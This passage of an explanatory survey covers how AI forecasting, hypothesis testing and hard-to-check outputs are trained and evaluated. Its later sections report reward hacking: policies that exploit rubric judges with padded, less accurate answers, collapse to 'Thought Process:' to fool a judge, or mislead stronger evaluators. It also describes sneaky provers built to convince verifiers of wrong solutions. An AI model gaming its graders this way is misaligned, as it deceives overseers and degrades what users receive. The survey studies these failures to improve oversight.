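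Later experiments have changed the score, the questions and the way the model gets its information. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper but penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A language model with access to later news determined how each of about 5,000 generated questions had turned out. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, training lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and halved its calibration error. A model seven times larger scored 0.211. The starting score was hardly better than always answering 50 percent, so there was much room for improvement. The comparison did not include human forecasters.

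That trivial baseline matters even more for *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to search for its own evidence. The paper reports that the model beat four leading commercial models, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). But answering 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.25 and beaten all five models. The market scored 0.189. The questions were hard by design, since Afifi and colleagues kept only those that the market priced between 10 and 90 percent and hid the price from the models. Training did reduce the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, so the model got better at estimating its own uncertainty, even though it didn't learn much about the events.

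Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, report that training on single outcomes makes calibration worse in practice. One outcome is a very noisy guide to a probability because a team with a 90 percent chance of winning still sometimes loses. For American football, they instead based the reward on how often teams had won from similar positions in thousands of past games. Their small model became as well calibrated as the betting market. But a simple statistical table reached the same Brier score, and nobody can compile such a table for a question like whether two governments will sign a treaty.

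The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) suggests comparing the trained model with an untrained one whose forecasts go through a separate program that corrects their calibration, using the same data and computing power. This would help show what this training adds. If the untrained model with correction did as well, the training would have taught the model little about forecasting itself. There is some evidence of a wider benefit. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on questions made from daily news. It matched a model with 120 billion parameters at forecasting and invented fewer answers on a separate test of factual knowledge.

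### AI forecasters and human ones

When Metaculus (2026) launched a public comparison of AI and human forecasters in February, its professionals were still ahead, but it projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. The gap had not been closing steadily. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, bots scored below professionals in four consecutive quarterly contests, and the gap was widest in the last one, in the second quarter of 2025.

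The results changed quickly after that. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth.

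Both results have weaknesses. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares new AI systems with superforecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The two groups answered different questions at different times, so comparing them depends on a statistical model. "Statistically indistinguishable" also means only that the data do not show a difference, which is more likely when fewer questions have resolved.

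In a forecasting cup, people and machines answer the same questions at the same time, but the results reflect luck as well as skill. The winner among hundreds of entrants has usually been lucky. Entrants who care only about coming first may also benefit from exaggerating their forecasts, because a proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in people who want a good average score. Luck is a less likely explanation for three places in the top five than for one. Even so, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. He thinks AI agents are now close to human forecasters, which he doubted a year earlier.

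The market price is a more demanding standard. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price on some questions, so an entrant could just repeat it. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) analysed the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August and found none that reliably beat the price after correcting for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median did not beat it either. An AI can therefore equal expert forecasters on these questions and still add little to what a user could learn from the market price. Its forecasts would be more valuable on the many questions that have no market.

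Some forecasting questions are conditional, such as how a new law would affect crime. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and researchers are preparing a new test. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because if the law never passes, no one can observe its effect.

### What outcomes cannot easily teach

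A model that forecasts the effect of a policy in 2035 can't receive its reward until 2035, so developers favour questions that resolve quickly. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a program collected questions every evening about the next day, had a model search the web and answer them, and updated the model a day later. Forecasts from three small models improved over eight days. The program discarded an average of 36 percent of the questions because it could not find their outcomes in time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes a similar problem in evaluation, where the resolved questions are mostly short-range. Skill at predicting tomorrow's temperature in Dallas may be weak evidence of skill at predicting a war.

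Developers can avoid the wait by using past questions, but then the answer may leak. A search engine may return an article from after the event, or the model may have read about it in training. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a dataset contains only resolved questions, one that asks whether something will happen by the end of next year has probably resolved early because it happened. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues removed such questions from their test set and used another model to find headlines that revealed too much.

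Afifi and colleagues filtered everything their model read with a list of banned sites, a program that checked dates, and a language model that judged each result. These filters also block legitimate evidence. In one published example, the question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. A filter rejected a Wikipedia article about his 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear agreement. The model then reasoned about what he might do "if elected 2024", answered 20 percent, and earned an excellent score of 0.04 because no meeting took place. Scoring by outcome, like scoring against an answer key, can reward a forecast whose reasoning is badly out of date.

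Questions about the future prevent this kind of leak. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), the training questions resolve only after the model has finished its research, so no search can find the answer. *FutureWorld* also uses such questions, but it lets models read prediction markets. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to look up the odds, a possibility Han and colleagues do not rule out.

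Thousands of questions may also provide much less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 events an 80 percent chance. If the events are independent, about 80 will happen, give or take 4. If they all depend on the result of one election, either all 100 will happen or none will, and one time in five an excellent forecaster will look very bad. Impressive betting records can also mislead, because the many people who lose their bets go unreported. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in the history of the market Kalshi, and people heard about him because he won.

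Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of failing, but a trusted AI system's published forecast of 95 percent would frighten enough customers into withdrawing their money to raise the chance to 95 percent. Publishing 10 percent leaves the chance at 10 percent and gives an expected Brier score of 0.09. Publishing 95 percent gives an expected score below 0.05. Both forecasts are accurate once published, but the one that makes the bank likely to fail gets the better (lower) expected score. The Brier score is proper only if the forecaster can't affect the outcome.

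For most questions this influence is probably still slight. The founder of the forecasting company Mantic says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that its customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions, and he guesses that the effect on markets is small. A developer can rule out the effect in training by using past events, which no forecast can change, or by keeping forecasts secret until the outcome is known. But using past events brings back the leaks, and secrecy is of little use to a company that sells forecasts.

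### Testing a hypothesis by its consequences

To check a claim such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a signalling protein of the immune system), somebody has to derive an observable consequence and look for it rather than wait for an event. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system in which language models do this. One model proposes a consequence and a test, with access to only the names and descriptions of the available datasets. A second checks whether the test is relevant to the hypothesis. A third writes and runs the analysis.

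The null hypothesis here is that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2. Each analysis produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but a tester who keeps running tests will eventually get one by chance. With a p-value cutoff of 10 percent, three independent tests of a true null hypothesis have a 27 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

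POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value to avoid this. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Multiplying e-values is like betting everything on each round of a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 will have at most $1 on average, so the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 10 percent. Likewise, a tester who accepts at most a 10 percent chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis can multiply the e-values and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the product reaches 10. If three tests give 2, 3 and 2, the product is 2, then 6, then 12, and the tester can stop. The limit holds for any number of tests, provided that each e-value is valid given the earlier results.

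In the published ZAP70 example, the figures match the conversion e = 1/(2√p):

| Test | p-value | E-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZAP70 physically binds to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ZAP70 is more active in tissues where the pathway's genes are | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Variants that alter ZAP70's activity also alter the pathway's | not completed | apparently 0.5 | not given |
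| Rare ZAP70 variants go with related immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.78 |

The product passed 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis. This is ordinary significance testing, in which POPPER tries to refute the denial of a hypothesis and counts success as support. If the product doesn't reach 10, the hypothesis is unconfirmed, not refuted. The method differs somewhat from what Popper himself recommended, which was that scientists try to refute the hypothesis they believed in.

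Huang and colleagues shuffled the data so that no real relationships remained, then counted how often POPPER still accepted a hypothesis. The limit for this error rate was 10 percent.

| False acceptances | Published findings from six fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Combining p-values by an older method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

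The POPPER paper reports that the method stays below the limit everywhere. It slightly exceeds the limit in the first column, though the excess is well within the margin of error. With the real data, POPPER accepted between 58 and 64 percent of the hypotheses treated as true. Nine computational biologists who tried the interleukin-2 hypotheses had similar error and success rates but took nearly ten times as long. With so few people, the study could have missed a considerable difference in those rates.

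The mathematical guarantee depends on the language models performing well. When Huang and colleagues used a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78 percent of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. The theorem assumes that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every derived test is also true. The relevance check is meant to ensure this, but it relies on another model's judgment. That model rated 85 percent of a sample of tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while three of the paper's authors gave that rating to 77 percent.

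The ZAP70 example seems to break the assumption. ZAP70 and the genes of the interleukin-2 pathway are both active in T cells, a kind of immune cell, so tissues with more T cells will show more of both whether or not one regulates the other. The second test would therefore probably have given a small p-value even if the hypothesis were false. Without that test, the final product would have been about 5.8, too low to accept the hypothesis. The measured error rates can't reveal mistakes of this kind, because shuffling the data destroys misleading correlations along with the meaningful ones.

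### Anthropic's enzymes

POPPER analysed existing data, but a laboratory can test a proposal on new material, as Anthropic's new biology laboratory did in 2026. On 23 September, the company said that Claude had found an unusual system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, about 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the agents narrowed these to 3,500 and then to the 20 most compelling, and that one agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Similar repeats occur in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind today's main gene-editing tools. Anthropic's scientists gave the initial direction and did the laboratory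 work.

The prompt was a request for "interesting new examples", which no result could have contradicted. A search through so many candidates is also likely to find something striking by chance. The testable claims came afterwards, and some have better support than others. Anyone with the sequences can check that the repeats are there. Laboratory experiments are needed to establish whether they form a working system with the enzyme, and the researchers have not determined what the sequences do. Nobody has shown that the system edits genes, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company suspected it could be a new gene-editing mechanism. To show that it does, someone would have to use it to change DNA at a chosen place and find no change when a necessary part is missing. The geneticist Aaron Engelhart called the results interesting but preliminary, and they had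 not gone through peer review.

Whether Claude discovered the system is a separate question. Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that he had regularly used Claude for his work, had shared key findings with it, and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biologists could not read them. It also acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself, and claimed only that Claude had recognized the pattern around it.

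Mestre's account weakens the claim that the finding was new, but if it is right, two groups reached the same finding, which makes it more likely to be true. How much more likely depends on whether they worked independently. If Claude had learned of the system from Mestre's drafts, its agreement with him would add little. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre also says his group had analysed the same experimental data from 2022 that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. An error in those data could have misled both groups, even if Claude had not been trained on Mestre's drafts.

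No laboratory experiment can settle the dispute over credit, because the enzymes behave the same way whoever found them. Outsiders would need to search Claude's training data, which Anthropic holds. Anthropic could also repeat the enzyme search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first shared his findings. If that model noticed the same pattern, Claude would not have needed his work to find it. If it didn't, the reason might be that the older model was less capable.

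## Outputs that no program can check outright

No program or experiment can settle whether an essay is clear or medical advice is well judged. Developers still train models on such outputs, but in place of a direct check they use lists of criteria, judge models, critics, debates between models, and how consistently a model gives the same answer. How well these substitutes can work depends partly on whether judging an output is easier than producing it.

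### When checking is easier than producing

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how hard tasks are to do with how hard the results are to check. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Work done in advance, such as writing an answer key or program tests, can sometimes make checking easier.

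Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He names five conditions that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, not only accept or reject them.

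Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and models have solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties have trouble becoming popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The law is a plausible rule of thumb, but nobody has measured the proportion in it.

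A layperson can check that photos load on a website like Instagram, but not that strangers are unable to read private messages. This weakens one of his examples, that a layperson can quickly check whether such a website works.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth attributes the belief that checking a solution is easier than finding one to a habit of thinking about problems in the class NP. These are roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as equations, so the belief rests on examples that are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no computer can check this for every possible program.

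A commenter replied that a requester doesn't have to be able to tell whether every possible program stops. If someone asks for a program that stops and can't tell whether the one they get does, they can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. This is a good answer when the other party is careless. Another participant objected that an adversary could write a program that looks obviously fine but isn't, and that it is easier to write secure software than to verify that somebody else's is secure.

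The first commenter granted this but argued that a particular security flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, so AI systems could help by finding flaws. A third participant asked how that would ever end, since fixing each reported flaw doesn't show that none remains, which is the same asymmetry Popper described.

### Adding up a list of criteria

A rubric replaces one hard question, such as whether an explanation is good, with several narrower ones. Suppose a developer wants a model to explain insertion sort to a beginner. The rubric might give 3 points for saying that the method inserts each number into the part already in order, 2 for a worked example and 1 for defining every technical term, with −4 for any false statement. A judge model then answers yes or no to each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement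 Learning*, use this formula:

reward = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / (sum of the sizes of all weights)

An explanation that makes the main point, gives an example and contains no false statements, but leaves a term undefined, scores (3 + 2 + 4) / 10 = 0.9. A blank page scores 0.4 because it contains no false statements.

Experts write some rubrics, such as the ones physicians wrote for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations. Language models write many others, often working from a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained on rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, while a policy trained on rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers scored 32.0.

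Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, distinguished two ways that grading by rubric can go wrong. The judge can misapply the rubric, or the rubric can omit something important. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same responses by the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in the reward.

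Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of the medical criteria, wrongly accepted 10.3 percent and wrongly rejected 6.8 percent. The paper calls the last two figures false positive and false negative rates, but they are shares of all the criteria, since the three figures add up to 100. If 30 percent of the criteria were met, the actual false positive rate would be about 15 percent, and 31 percent of the judge's acceptances would be wrong.

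Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria the policy had newly earned credit for and counted those that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge during training | Subject | Share of new credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
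| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They gave credit when a response met only some parts of a criterion, credited claims that the response only implied, and accepted responses that were on topic but did not make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. These mistakes also affected the policy's quality. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

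A developer may be able to notice this without a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write responses given the rubric, then measured how much less probability the policy assigned to those responses without it. The difference shrank as the policy learned to do what the rubric required. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, although the training reward kept rising.

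A better judge does not help with faults that the rubric never mentions. The panel compared medical responses from the model before and after training with the strong judge. Its members preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

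The likely reason is that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and only 8.6 percent rewarded accuracy or avoiding a fault. Someone writing a rubric can list what a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer could be misleading, padded or slightly false. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, and its responses became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they did not train on rubrics with a different balance. They also ran each configuration only once.

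The judges who ruled against the trained model had no criteria to apply, so their verdict was closer to approval than to a check. Trained models misled evaluators in the experiments of Wen and colleagues, but here the judges caught a decline that the rubric rewarded. The judges might dislike long answers, though that would not explain the rise in false claims.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at each training step, so the policy never trains on quite the same rubric twice. This may stop a policy from tailoring its responses to particular criteria, but it cannot penalize a fault that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training starts.

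### How far to trust a judge model

Some judge models accept responses with no content. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which the response was only a symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening, such as "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 80.6 percent of the time and GPT-4o 14.6 percent. When researchers trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94 percent of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

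Policies can also exploit less obvious biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see when a policy began to use them. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. The bias that changes a single score most is therefore not always the most harmful in training, because the policy has to come across it first.

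A stronger judge can leave the problem in place and make it harder to notice. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies were trained against judges that reasoned before answering. The policies learned to write outputs that also fooled the more capable judge used for the final evaluation, and one reached a win rate of 89.6 percent on a creative-writing benchmark. The panel in the rubric study could have a similar weakness, although its members came from three companies.

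Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they make the same mistakes. If nine judges were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 98 percent of the time. Three such judges would manage 90 percent. Suppose instead that every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ. A standard formula then gives the number of independent votes that n judges are worth:

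independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found nine leading judges to be worth about two independent votes. By this formula, a correlation of 0.44 between the judges would produce that result.

Judge models also copy human taste. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cite an earlier finding that strong judge models match human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, but favour longer responses, responses in a particular position and their own writing. If a developer asks such a model which of two poems is better, the answer is a prediction of human approval. Asking whether a response states the maximum dose of a drug is closer to a check, because anyone can find the answer by reading the response. Even so, a judge model can get these narrower questions wrong, as the judges in the rubric study did many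 times.

### Critics that look for the error

When an output has to meet a long list of criteria, a critic can name the one it probably fails, so that the judge checks only that one. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a short biography, a second model, the critic, picks out a fact that is likely to be wrong, and an outside validator checks that fact against Wikipedia. The critic earns 1 if the fact is wrong, the writer earns 1 if it is right, and the other model earns 0. Both models train on these rewards, so the writer has to improve as the critic gets better at finding mistakes.

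The argument for checking only one fact is short. Let the result on each criterion be 1 if the output meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

output meets every criterion = lowest result on any criterion

If a writer does well on its weakest criterion, it does well on all of them. This holds exactly only if the critic finds a failed criterion whenever one exists and the validator makes no mistakes.

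The procedure is much like attempted refutation. "Every fact in this biography is correct" is a general claim, and one false fact contradicts it. The severity of the test depends on the critic. After training, the biographies had about 27 facts each, three of them wrong. Checking one fact at random would expose an error about 11 percent of the time, while a perfect critic would expose one every time with a single check.

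The table gives the averages for eight-sentence biographies by a model with eight billion parameters.

| Training method | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | none |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | none |
| Validator checks every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic chooses what to check | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

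The critic mainly reduced the number of checks, since the gain in accuracy over checking everything was small. The results were similar for programming, where the critic proposed inputs on which the program might fail. Training with the critic raised the model's average score over several benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for training on ordinary tests, and needed 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million.

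Wu and colleagues also froze the critic to see whether it had to keep learning. On programming tasks, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent over three rounds, as the writer learned to avoid the mistakes the critic looked for. On biographies by a smaller model, the share of correct facts was slightly higher with the frozen critic than with one that kept learning, 82.5 percent against 81.7. But the writer achieved this by saying less, and each biography had 17.8 correct facts instead of 21.6. Wu and colleagues reasonably call that gain superficial, which implies that their main measure omits something they wanted.

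When the validator gave random verdicts, the same smaller model ended up less accurate than before training. So although the method reduces the number of checks, it still needs something that can carry them out. Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to stories and scientific writing. A critic could claim that a story's ending is implausible, but a validator could not check that claim against Wikipedia.

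### Debate

When no validator exists, a person or a weaker model can decide whether the critic is right. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. They hoped that false claims would be harder than true ones to defend against a capable opponent.

Suppose two models disagree about the result of a thousand-step calculation that the judge could not redo. One debater can point to the step where the other went wrong, and the judge has to check only that step. Elasky and colleagues summarize a theoretical result of this kind. In a suitable protocol, the honest debater needs only an amount of computation that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, and the dishonest debater gains no advantage even from exponentially more computation.

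Such guarantees assume that the debaters can narrow a dispute to something small and that the judge then decides it correctly. A dishonest debater may prevent this narrowing by giving an argument so tangled that nobody can locate the flaw. A protocol proposed in later theoretical work is meant to reduce that risk. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis showing that a dishonest debater can also win if the judge's errors are systematic.

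In early experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge had not seen. This shows that debaters can pass on evidence, but not that they help a judge who already has all of it. Elasky and colleagues tested this harder case on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree. They compared this debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and nobody replies. The table gives the change in the judge's score, which weights its performance on correct and incorrect answers equally.

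| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The first gain was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's claims without checking them. Both conditions failed in the same pairings, so these five pairings cannot show which one matters more. Most of the benefit came from a single independent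 critique, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so these experiments are better evidence for critics than for debate.

Carro and colleagues also used human judges. They chose scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the subject. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. After the debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could be due to chance.

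Debate therefore corrected some mistakes, but guessing would have been right half the time. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is too few for 57.6 percent to be clearly better than guessing. Weighted voting among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. However, their test gives that rise a p-value of 1.0, so it is not evidence of a benefit.

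The contrast in the paper's title also needs qualifying. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that may have been due to chance. Even then, Claude Sonnet 4 was right much more often than the people. The models started with far fewer mistakes to correct, so their results are not directly comparable with the people's.

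Most of these experiments used debate only to judge finished answers, but a few researchers have trained models on the debate's outcome. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another study, from 2026, debate training produced less reward hacking than ordinary training on a judge model's ratings.

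### Training a model to be easy to check

The commenter who would send back an unclear program wanted outputs that people can check. Training on correctness alone can make outputs harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to solve grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than the solutions the model wrote before training.

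Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent this with a game between a large prover model and a much smaller verifier model. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover then writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solutions, and the cycle repeats.

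Ideally, the helpful prover is always correct and the verifier always accepts its solutions (completeness). The verifier also rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that these properties hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first, the prover gives its best reply, and neither can gain by changing its strategy. The theorem assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which isn't true of real models, and it doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium.

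By the end of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those from before training, and the prover solved many more problems. Training to convince a small model had thus made solutions easier for people to judge. The game was stable when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but not when it had a ten-thousandth. When the two were equal, the verifier did not become harder to fool, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes. People also found the sneaky solutions harder to catch in later rounds, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

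The helpful prover solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with about 80 percent for the model trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by training a solver only for correctness and having a translator rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the final answer. The solver was correct on 57.0 percent of the test problems, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for their version of the original game. They used a small, older model and did not test whether people found the translations easier to follow.

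Kim and Lee's translator also has to preserve only the solver's answer, so the clear argument it writes may differ from the one the solver used. OpenAI's formalization of its Navier–Stokes paper had a similar problem. A different but valid argument is good enough for someone who wants to know whether the answer is right, but it could mislead someone who wants to know how the model reached it.

Both games need an answer key during training, so developers would have to hope that the habit of writing checkable solutions carries over to problems without one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes another approach, Self-Proving Models, in which a hand-written verifier questions the model each time it answers a user. The verifier should reject wrong answers from any prover. This gives users a way to check each answer, but only on tasks for which somebody knows how to write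 a verifier.

### Agreement with itself

A developer can also train a model without an answer key, a judge or a critic by rewarding it for giving consistent answers. The model answers each question several times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every response that gives it. This can work because a model's wrong answers often differ from one another, while its correct answers match.

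The rewards can look more reliable than they are. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37 percent of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92 percent of the rewards were. Suppose the model answers the earlier primes question eight times, giving 75 twice and six other wrong answers once each. The majority answer, 75, is wrong, but six of the eight rewards are right because those six responses are also wrong and get no reward. The two responses of 75 each have an advantage of +1.73, so training makes 75 more common. Once every response is 75, all eight rewards are wrong and every advantage is zero, so training on this question no longer corrects the model.

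Gupta and Joshi describe one long training run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent. A developer watching only the reward would have thought both runs were going well.

Majority voting has also produced large gains, mostly in short training on small sets of questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 2024 AIME problems. This model family also improved with random rewards, and its training data may have included those problems, so the gain is weak evidence for the method. Pooled results from three other models suggest that the method mostly makes a model give its usual answers more often. Those models lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7 percent, although their accuracy on a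 single attempt stayed level or rose.

An outside check can prevent the collapse. The system mentioned earlier, which translates answers into formal statements, can provide one if the majority answer counts only when a prover can prove it in Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers, and two other models gave similar results. A check that sometimes accepts wrong answers, as this one does, can evidently be good enough for training, at least if the policy doesn't learn to trigger the errors.

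The repair works for mathematics because answers can be compared and translated into formal statements. Two essays on the same subject will almost never be identical, so there is no majority to count unless a judge model decides which essays agree. Even in mathematics, a developer may not need to check everything. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which true answers to a fifth of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

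## What human judgment still decides

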